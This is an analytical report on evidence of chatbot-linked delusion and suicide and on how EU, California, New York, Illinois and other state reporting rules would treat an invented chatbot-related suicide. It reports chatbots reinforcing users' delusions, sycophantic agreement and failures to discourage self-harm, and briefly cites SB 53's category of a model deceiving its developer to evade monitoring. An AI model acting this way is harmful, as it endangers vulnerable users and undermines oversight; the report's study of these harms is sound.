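With enough messages, researchers can test such sequences statistically. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) models 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions. In the model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. After t turns, the influence is β × e^(−λt), where β is its initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. It is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a message is delusional.

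The user's influence on the chatbot was initially much stronger than the chatbot's influence on the user (β = 5.68 versus 1.25), but it faded faster (λ = 1.51 versus 0.86). After a little over two turns, the chatbot's influence was greater. A version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the data significantly worse.

This is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echo their users, but it isn't proof of cause. The chatbot's past messages help predict the user's next one, even after accounting for the user's own past messages. Mehta and colleagues note that something outside the chat could still explain the pattern. For example, a user whose mania is building overnight may first draw grandiose replies from the chatbot and then become more delusional because of the mania. The data also contain errors. The researchers used a language model to label the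 messages, and most human raters agreed with it on only about two-thirds of the user messages it labelled delusional.

A log also lets researchers test how a different chatbot would have replied. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 people's conversations to other models. By their measure, the rate of delusional behaviour was 86% in the original replies and 16% in those of GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. But GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored only 50% when given the same excerpts again. The researchers had chosen excerpts because the replies were harmful, so a second attempt by the same model was likely to look better. An investigator who compares a notorious conversation with a new model's replies could easily mistake this selection effect for an improvement in the model.

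The same study shows why a report should include more than the last few messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the tested model failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, and 41% of the time once the researchers included 350 earlier messages.

But they never showed the new replies to the people concerned, so the experiment can't show whether a better answer would have kept anyone well. Logs also don't show whether the person slept, took their medication or talked to a friend, and they can be incomplete because people delete chats and use more than one chatbot. It can even be hard to tell whether a user means what they write. Moore and colleagues, who collected the 19 people's logs, describe a participant who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

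### Evidence that could settle the question

Linking operators' usage data to health records would provide the most useful evidence. Researchers could then compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little or not at all. They could also compare the same person's weeks of heavy and light use, which would rule out differences between people, such as family history, as an explanation. Neither comparison could fully establish that heavy use caused an illness, because people may use the chatbot most when they are already becoming ill. Daily data would help, especially if they showed whether sleep or chatbot use changed first.

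Hospital records alone can't show that a chatbot caused harm. Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients but state that their design cannot establish causation. They call for studies that follow patients over time and include chat logs. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that the real-world effect of chatbots on suicide risk among young people remains unknown.

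A model update offers a natural experiment because the operator changes the product for millions of people on a known date, for reasons unrelated to any one user's health. The clearest candidate is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly sycophantic. But ChatGPT also gained memory across chats that month, so even a sudden rise in harm could have come from either change.

Short-lived faults are also hard to detect. If 80,000 users die by suicide each year, about 880 die in any four days, and that number could vary by nearly 60 in either direction by chance alone. A faulty update that lasted four days would have to raise suicides by about 7% to stand out, even if investigators knew of every death. Hospital admissions or crisis calls might show an effect sooner because there are more of them. An operator could learn much more by giving each new version to a random group of users first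 and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's.

Controlled trials provide the best evidence of cause, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to see whether people become delusional. Researchers can more easily test for benefits. In a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used the therapy chatbot Therabot improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. This is little evidence about general-purpose chatbots, because staff supervised Therabot's conversations. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because almost any regular support might have helped.

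Trials could still test for harm indirectly. Researchers could randomly assign some users a version that challenges grand claims or suggests a break late at night, and the rest the ordinary version. If fewer people in the first group became ill, the ordinary version probably contributed to the harm.

### Why reporting systems ask for suspicion

Nobody who files a report could carry out studies like these. A sister may know when her brother stopped sleeping, the hospital has his diagnosis, and the operator has the chat log and the number of users. If each of them waited for proof before reporting, nobody would combine this information, and researchers wouldn't know which model or kind of conversation to study.

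Regulators can also act on a set of cases when no single case is convincing. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, a signal usually requires more than one report. The centre judges a series of cases by the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list that includes the strength of an association, its consistency and whether a larger dose has a larger effect. The Crohn's disease medicine infliximab has had a boxed warning about lymphoma in the US since 2006, although Selvaraj and colleagues later rated the drug no higher than a "possible" cause in any of their cases.

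Suspicion has to rest on more than the person's use of a chatbot, or tens of thousands of coincidental deaths would qualify every year. A relative or clinician should be able to give a reason, such as a conversation that encouraged a delusion or a crisis that got worse as use increased. The reason doesn't have to be conclusive, and the record should list the chatbot as a suspected cause until an investigation supports a firmer conclusion.

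## What do general AI incident rules cover, and what do they leave out?

Device rules apply only to products whose makers intend a medical use. General AI incident rules have no such limit, and most of them mention death or harm to health. Whether they cover the cases that device rules miss depends on a few words in each text.

A 41-year-old man talks about his depression with a general-purpose chatbot for five months, then dies by suicide. His brother finds the conversations and sends them to the operator. The chatbot made several crisis referrals but also repeatedly agreed with him that nothing in his life would improve. No newspaper has covered the death, and the family hasn't sued. The operator's staff now have reason to suspect that the chatbot contributed to the death, and they must decide whether they are required to tell anyone.

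### The EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. The definition also covers those that lead to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

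The man's death could meet this definition, because one death is enough and the AI system can lead to it "indirectly". Any influence the chatbot had would have worked through his own state of mind and decisions.

The duty to report is much narrower than the definition. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, only providers of "high-risk AI systems" have to report serious incidents. These are mainly systems for listed purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so its provider wouldn't normally have to report the case. If the operator had sold the chatbot as a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the death would fall under the medical device rules.

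The provider of a high-risk system must report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit for other serious harm to health is 15 days. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last rule would be valuable for chatbots, because their operators can replace a model within days.

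The brother has no role in this procedure. Companies and public bodies that use a high-risk system have their own duties, but the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 73 doesn't require relatives to report or give them a way to do so.

The Act doesn't specify whether harm to health includes mental harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes it, listing "serious psychological disease" as serious harm. It treats a disease as serious when it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. A condition that requires a hospital stay also counts. Delusions that kept a man from working for three weeks might therefore qualify, even if he never went to hospital. Dependence would be harder to include, because a heavy user who has withdrawn from friends may have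 no recognised disease.

Other passages in the draft would make chatbot cases easier to exclude. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, but a chatbot that agrees with a despairing user may be behaving as its training led it to. The draft also treats a system's failure to meet its provider's stated performance as a malfunction, but this would help include chatbot cases only if the provider had documented how the chatbot should respond in a crisis. Finally, the draft requires that the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. This test is hard to meet for a suicide, and drug companies do not face it.

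The draft also excludes harm caused by a user's "wrong, unexpected use", but it includes misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. An operator that publishes weekly estimates of suicidal conversations would struggle to argue that such conversations are unexpected.

The European Commission was supposed to issue this guidance by August 2, 2025. Instead, it opened a consultation on a draft that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Two months later, in its proposal to amend the Act, it still listed the guidance as under preparation. The draft therefore indicates how officials read the law, but it doesn't bind companies.

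*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's start dates in July 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which gives the amended text, the Act in general has applied since August 2, 2026, but the sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems will apply only from December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, isn't in those sections, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists it as applicable since August 2026. The reporting duty has therefore started before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and it is hard to see how an authority could enforce it against many companies until those rules apply.

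A more basic difficulty is that incident rules depend on identifying an event, which a final version of the guidance wouldn't change. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, considers how a chatbot could reinforce a person's negative emotional state over weeks, months or years. He notes that the Act recognises significant harm that accumulates over time, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from prolonged conversations that seem insignificant one by one. His argument is about preventing harm, mainly from therapeutic chatbots, but it also applies to reporting because there may be no single message in the invented case that looks like an incident.

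### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act also covers the model underneath a chatbot. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Systemic risk is roughly a large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities, and the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

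The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It relies on the Act's definition of a serious incident, but its reporting deadlines explicitly cover mental health. Companies have 10 days to report "a death of a person" and 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health, "mental and/or physical". The Code also lists public mental health among the examples that companies should consider when identifying systemic risks.

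So the Code can cover the invented case, because its definition includes "a death of a person". The company must report if its model directly or indirectly led to the death, or if it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The transcript and the brother's letter should be enough for a reasonable suspicion, but the company makes that judgement itself. If its lawyers think the crisis referrals show the chatbot was helping, they may decide there is nothing to report, and the AI Office may never learn that anyone considered the question. A company that denied causing the death, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, might also conclude that it had no reasonable suspicion, though a company can deny liability and still suspect that its model led to the death.

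One death is probably enough to require a report, because the Code sets a deadline for reporting one. But a company could also argue that a single suicide isn't systemic, and the chapter exists to manage systemic risks. The experts who led the drafting also urged the Commission to apply these duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. That limit could exclude harm from a chatbot agreeing with a despairing person, which doesn't take advanced capabilities and which much older models did readily.

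The duty also falls on the company that provides the model, which may not be the company that runs the chatbot. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT. But when a companion app uses another company's model, that company has to report incidents even though the app's operator has the transcripts. The Code partly deals with this by requiring signatories to tell other companies and users about direct reporting channels, where these exist. Signatories also have to look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports and social media posts.

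A report under the Code would be far more informative than most newspaper accounts. The first version must include the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the model, the chain of events, and the company's response. The company then adds an analysis of the causes, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any failure of its safeguards. It must also describe related patterns found in its monitoring, such as near misses. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and its final report is due within 60 days after that.

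The public will see little of what is reported. The AI Office has to treat the information as confidential. The Code also states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) notes that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

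The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list, and neither is Character.AI, which runs one of the best-known companion chatbots. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 if its model has systemic risk, but it can show compliance in another way.

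The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act's fines for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2026. The Commission published a form for serious incident reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a company could still argue that it has no duty to report a death involving an older model.

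### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

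SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

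A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a "single incident", and the model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

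One man's suicide is below the threshold of 50 people, but lowering the threshold wouldn't be enough to include it. If a faulty update contributed to 60 suicides among people who had never met, the developer could argue that these were 60 incidents with one death each. The deaths also might not involve conduct on the list, since encouraging someone to die by suicide is a separate offence from murder in California.

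The third kind of incident is the most likely to cover the invented case because it has no minimum number of victims, but the case doesn't meet its "loss of control" requirement. The chatbot answered its user's questions on the service its operator intended, and the operator could have changed or stopped it at any time. Lawmakers were plainly thinking of a model that escapes human direction, although a lawyer could argue that a chatbot whose safeguards weaken over five months is out of control in some sense.

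New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will apply from January 2027. The version the legislature first passed set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments later brought the law's definitions close to California's, including the threshold of more than 50 people. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, shorter than California's, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The invented case would fail to qualify for the same reasons as in California.

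Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as even narrower than the EU's rules, because they cover only a few developers and are limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires anyone to publish the individual reports. From 2027, California's emergency office will send the governor and the legislature an anonymised summary each year, but it can't include suicides that developers didn't have to report.

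The narrow scope makes sense for laws about disasters. Officials who expect a few reports a year can investigate each one, but they might overlook a report of a stolen model if they also received thousands about individual users. But the narrow scope means that a year without critical safety incidents would provide no information about psychological harm.

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, shows how lawmakers could add individual harm to a law of this kind. It has its own rules on catastrophic risk, with the same threshold of more than 50 people, but it also creates a "child safety incident". Companies with large chatbots would have 15 days to report even a single incident to the state's attorney general, and members of the public could report one too. Adam Raine's death might have qualified if he had lived in Illinois and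 the law had been in force.

The 41-year-old's death would not be a reportable incident, because the victim has to be a "minor". The definition of an incident also requires "death or bodily injury". The bill's definition of a child safety *risk* includes severe emotional distress, so a company would have to assess that risk in advance, but it wouldn't have to report a teenager's psychosis if there was no physical injury. The bill also defines the risk in terms of a chatbot that a frontier developer operates with its own model, so it might not cover a companion app that pays to use another company's model.

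### General product safety

The EU also has the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products that have no more specific safety rules. Manufacturers must tell national authorities without undue delay about accidents, including events "associated with the use of a product" that lead to death or to serious effects on health, whether permanent or temporary. They must report even a single case, and the product doesn't have to be high-risk. The AI Act's preamble describes this regulation as a safety net for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk.

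The regulation may not cover the invented case, mainly because it defines a product as any "item" that consumers are likely to use, including one supplied as part of a service. It doesn't mention software, though the EU's newer directive on product liability does so explicitly. A phone or a talking toy is clearly an item, but it is much less clear that a chatbot on a website is one, and its operator would probably call it a service.

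It is also unclear whether the duty covers mental harm. The list of health effects includes "illnesses", which could cover psychosis, but its other examples are mostly physical. The preamble mentions risks to mental health from digitally connected products, particularly for children. In the invented case the man died, so this question wouldn't arise. The dispute would be over whether the chatbot is a product and whether it caused his death, since the duty concerns accidents "caused by" a product. Until a court or regulator decides whether chatbots are products, a cautious company might report, but most others probably won't.

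### Public databases

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents have no legal mandate. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit published accounts. Its editors decide which to accept and how to group them. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to collect news stories and group them into incidents.

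Their definitions are broad enough to cover the invented case. The European Commission notes in its draft guidance that the OECD counts a death as a serious AI incident if the use of an AI system directly or indirectly led to it, whether or not the system is high-risk. But neither database would contain the case, because nobody has written about it publicly. The operator could keep the brother's letter on file for years, and neither database would break its own rules by omitting the case.

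Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse harm. They are especially likely to miss dependence, which may never involve a newsworthy event. The databases are still useful for identifying kinds of harm, since anyone can read the entries and the articles behind them.

People also use incident databases to judge whether harm is increasing, but they can be badly misleading for this purpose. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, among people in the United States. They found 8 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

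Most of the increase came from duplicate entries and general stories about how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Without these, the monitor contained one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. Four people were harmed in the 2025 cases.

| What Mengesha and colleagues counted or estimated | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 |
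| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated US conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its total is no easier to interpret. Only 6 of its 12 entries for 2025 were about individuals. Three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, including one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers tried to count instances of harm instead of entries, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the broader accounts.

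As with the Danish hospital notes, entries can rise because of more use or more attention as well as more harm. The Raine lawsuit alone produced many stories in 2025, and each could become a new entry. By the study's estimate, three times as many conversations about suicide or self-harm took place in 2025 as in 2024, so harm would have tripled even if chatbots had been equally safe in both years.

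To separate these effects, Mengesha and colleagues used the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm as a denominator. They estimated this number by applying OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning to estimated US users of all the main chatbots. Based on OpenAI's tests of its models in difficult conversations about suicide, they assumed that 60% of answers were undesirable until July 2025, falling to 8% by the last three months of the year. On these figures, the share of conversations in which the chatbot responded badly fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025, but the total still rose because many more people were using chatbots.

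The study classifies this trend as "mitigating", meaning that the number of conversations is growing while harm per conversation falls. It reports only medium confidence in this result. In simulations that allowed for errors in the estimates, the classification held 58.6% of the time. The trend was unclassifiable in 31.6% of simulations, and harm per conversation was rising in 9.8%.

Even this may be too strong. The 60% comes from tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so it probably overstates how often chatbots respond badly in ordinary ones. The estimated improvement is based entirely on OpenAI's measurements of its own models, which the researchers had to extend to every other company. They also assumed that the share of users in crisis stayed constant. The estimates count bad responses, not how many of the people who received them were harmed. The study is stronger evidence that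 the jump from 8 to 77 can't be taken at face value than that chatbots became safer.

The databases can't fix this by collecting more articles. Chung and colleagues did find 36 separate cases in four months of news coverage, compared with three in the OECD monitor for all of 2025, though their search also included psychosis and other countries. But Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harm, such as self-harm after chatbot use, is too private or diffuse for incident reports. They recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

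The table shows the result for the invented case under each regime, assuming the regime was in force where the man lived.

| Regime | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Publicity | Result for the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health linked to a high-risk system | Provider of the system | National authority | 10 days for a death, 15 for other harm to health | No duty to publish | Dropped at "high-risk" |
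| EU Code of Practice | Death or serious mental or physical harm that the model led to or may have led to | Signatory that provides the model | AI Office | 10 days for a death, 15 for other harm to health | Confidential | Caught at "a death of a person", if the company suspects a link |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, and some security breaches and deception by a model | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Dropped at "more than 50 people" and "loss of control" |
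| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Large frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports | Dropped for the same reasons |
| Illinois bill, child safety part | Death or bodily injury of a minor | Large chatbot provider | Attorney general | 15 days | No duty to publish | Dropped at "minor" |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Death or serious effect on health from a consumer product | Manufacturer | National authority | Without undue delay | No duty to publish individual reports | Uncertain at "item" |
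| AI Incident Database | Published account of harm | Anyone | Database editors | None | Public | Missing unless someone publishes the story |
| OECD monitor | News coverage | Nobody; software collects the stories | OECD | None | Public | Missing unless the press covers it |

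## What do chatbot laws make companies report?

Twelve US states have laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write, and to refer those users to help. These duties apply without 50 victims or a high-risk system. Where a law also requires a regular report, operators mostly have to state how many referrals the chatbot made.

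### The yearly count

California's SB 243, which passed in 2025, set the pattern. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, starting July 1, 2027. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year and describe its protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for keeping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. The report may not contain users' identifiers or personal information, and the office posts the data on its website.

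The report is aggregate, so it doesn't show what happened to any one person. If SB 243 covered the chatbot in the invented case of the 41-year-old man, his crisis referrals would count toward the operator's total, but the report would include nothing about his death or the chatbot's other replies.

Operators may also count referrals differently, because the section doesn't define a single referral or specify whether to count only users in California. One company might count every message that contains a hotline number, while another counts once per conversation. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which could be more than 100 referrals or far fewer, depending on the method.

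The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) analyzes an earlier draft of the law, from July of that year, which would have required operators to report how many interactions they detected suicidal thoughts in and how many times the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The draft would also have required regular independent audits, with a public summary of the results. The committee warned that compelled reports might raise free-speech problems. The final law doesn't require either count or the audits.

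Dropping the count of detected suicidal thoughts probably matters little, because it would depend on the same software that triggers the referrals. The other count would have been more useful because it concerned the chatbot's own behaviour. It would have needed a careful definition, since crisis counsellors also ask people directly whether they are thinking of suicide, and a chatbot that did so might be helping. But if the number jumped after a model update, officials would have had good reason to ask questions. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't require them to report the measurements.

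The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), as the House amended it on February 27, requires operators to post a report on a public website by December 31 each year. The report must give the number of referrals in the preceding calendar year and the details of the protocol. The bill also requires a further intervention, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The report doesn't have to include the number of those users, which would be much more informative than the number of referrals because it would show how often a referral wasn't enough.

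Washington's HB 2225 also relies on companies to post their figures publicly. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Posting takes little effort, and the public can see the figures without waiting for an agency. But if no agency collects the reports, somebody has to find each company's page, notice which companies haven't posted one, and work out whether they counted the same way.

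Colorado's approach is the most promising because the attorney general could ask for more than referrals. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), in the version the House amended on April 20, requires operators to report to the attorney general each year from July 2027. The reports must contain nearly the same information as California's, and the attorney general's office posts the data. But the attorney general can require any further metrics needed to determine the "efficacy and reliability" of the safeguards. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. The attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues.

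Not every state requires reports. New York's law requires a crisis protocol but no regular account of how often the chatbot uses it. Tobey and colleagues identify four principles behind the twelve laws, none of which is reporting: disclosure that the user is talking to AI, extra protection for minors, crisis detection, and limits on posing as a licensed professional. Early in 2026, bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska included public reporting (Future of Privacy Forum, *Common Chatbot Provisions*, 2026). Arizona's governor later vetoed the Arizona bill (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

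Annual totals also arrive late. California's first reports will cover 2026, and under Oregon's schedule a referral from January 2027 need not appear in a report until December 31, 2028. By contrast, a drug company has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected event. If a short-lived fault like the GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the number of referrals, an annual total would not show it.

### Why more referrals can be good news

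Suppose users have 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 10,000 of them show a risk of suicide. The operator's detection software flags 60% of these, or 6,000. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000, or 9,900. If each flag leads to one referral, the operator reports 15,900 referrals.

The next year the operator improves the software so that it catches 90% of the conversations that show risk. It now makes 9,000 correct referrals and the same 9,900 false ones, so the reported number rises by 19% to 18,900. A newspaper could easily report this as a worsening crisis, although no more people are at risk than before and the software misses only 1,000 of the conversations that show risk, down from 4,000.

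| Invented year | Conversations showing risk | Correct referrals | False alarms | Referrals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,900 | 15,900 |
| Software catches 90% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Software catches 90% and halves its false alarm rate | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 13,950 |
| Original software, but twice as many conversations show risk | 20,000 | 12,000 | 9,800 | 21,800 |

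The number of referrals can also fall when the software improves. If the operator halves the false alarm rate as well, it reports fewer referrals than it did with the original software. If the number of conversations showing risk doubles while the software stays the same, referrals rise by only 37%, because many of the original referrals were false alarms.

With three more figures, an official could work back to the number of conversations that showed risk. Call the total number of conversations N, the referrals R, the share of risky conversations that the software catches d, and the false alarm rate f. If A conversations show risk, then R = dA + f(N − A), and so

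A = (R − fN) / (d − f)

This gives (15,900 − 10,000) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 10,000 for the original software and (18,900 − 10,000) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 10,000 for the improved software. California requires companies to report R but not N, d or f.

Even with those figures, small errors in the rates would greatly change the estimate. If the operator believed its original false alarm rate was 1.2% instead of 1%, the same 15,900 referrals would seem to come from about 6,600 risky conversations. To estimate the rates well, people would have to read a random sample of conversations, including many the software had passed as safe. Colorado's attorney general could ask operators for this kind of check, which would be more useful than a longer description of their protocols.

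The formula still counts only conversations that showed risk, so it doesn't measure how many people came to harm. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Google by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man who died by suicide in October 2025 after developing a relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Google responded that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. A count of referrals would include that message, and the company could cite it as evidence that the protocol worked, but the count would give no one a reason to ask what else the chatbot had written.

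According to Tobey and colleagues, several states require protocols for problems other than suicide and self-harm, such as severe emotional crises or eating disorders. But the reports for California and Oregon count only referrals connected with suicide or self-harm, so they leave out harm to users who never mention either. For example, someone might become convinced over three weeks that he has discovered a new law of physics, or stop seeing friends because of a companion chatbot, without ever mentioning suicide.

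The referral count has some value. An operator with millions of users that reported 12 referrals in a year would probably have a broken detector, or none. Officials could also notice a large change at one company and ask why. But ranking companies by their totals might make the operator that looked least carefully for people in crisis appear safest.

### Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills meant to protect children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, adds provisions on reporting harm from chatbots and keeps the yearly referral report required by SB 243.

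A parallel bill, AB 2023, did not become law. GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026) records that it moved to the inactive file on August 30 at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119. In June the two bills were nearly identical, and both required more public reporting than SB 1119 does now.

The chaptered text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates two ways to report. From July 2027, operators that allow children to use a companion chatbot must give third parties, such as a teacher or an aunt, a way to report a child safety incident directly to the company. By January 2028, the attorney general must also set up a way for consumers to submit complaints about companion chatbots. This provision isn't limited to children, so the brother in the invented case might be able to use it.

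Neither provision requires the operator to investigate a report, count it or pass it to the attorney general. Nor does either require the attorney general to publish the complaints or look for patterns in them. The channels would still be an improvement for families who now have to choose between going to a lawyer and going to a journalist. Detecting a signal would depend on how the attorney general designed the complaint form and whether staff had time to compare the complaints.

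The law comes closest to requiring a case report when a child user dies or seriously self-harms. If an operator knows that this happened "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable, unless it has already done so. It must also keep, for at least three years, any record of a conversation that indicates self-harm or a risk of it. These records could be very valuable to an investigator. But this part of the law doesn't require the operator to tell any public authority, so the attorney general could remain unaware of such deaths even if the operator complies fully.

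The phrase "based on" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the conversations led to the death, and an operator that denied this might argue it had no duty to report. It could also mean that the operator learned of the death from the conversations, which would be rare because a chat usually stops when the user dies.

An operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. The text therefore allows an operator to choose the crisis line without notifying a parent, although Lecher's article describes the provision as a requirement to alert parents.

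SB 1119 also requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must cover severe psychological or emotional harm, a category broader than suicide that could include delusions or dependence. But the harm must be reasonably foreseeable "to a reasonable child". A company might argue that this excludes reactions that only an unusually vulnerable child would have, even though those children probably need the assessment most.

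Independent auditors will check whether operators comply, but the legislature considerably weakened the audit provisions over the summer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in June.

| Provision | SB 1119 in June 2026 | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties can report to the operator | Yes, and they could see other people's reports | Yes, without access to other reports |
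| Consumers can complain to the attorney general | Yes, by 2028 | Yes, by 2028 |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, with the first generally due by 2029 |
| Full audit report | Confidential, sent to the attorney general | Confidential, sent only if the attorney general asks for cause |
| Yearly public report by the attorney general | From 2028 | None |
| Researchers' access | Anonymised and aggregated audit data | None |

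The attorney general's yearly report might have been the most useful part of AB 2023's June version, which specified that it would cover topics including emerging risks to children and common failings across the industry. Under the signed law, operators publish a high-level summary of each audit on their websites. The attorney general gets a somewhat fuller summary, which must describe the auditor's findings on how the operator tested its safeguards. That summary could include detection and false alarm rates, but the law doesn't specifically require them.

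Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers many makers of companion apps. AB 1405, a separate law that Newsom signed the same week, sets standards for the auditors. SB 1119 has two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405 takes effect by January 2027. Both versions have the same deadlines and confidentiality rules.

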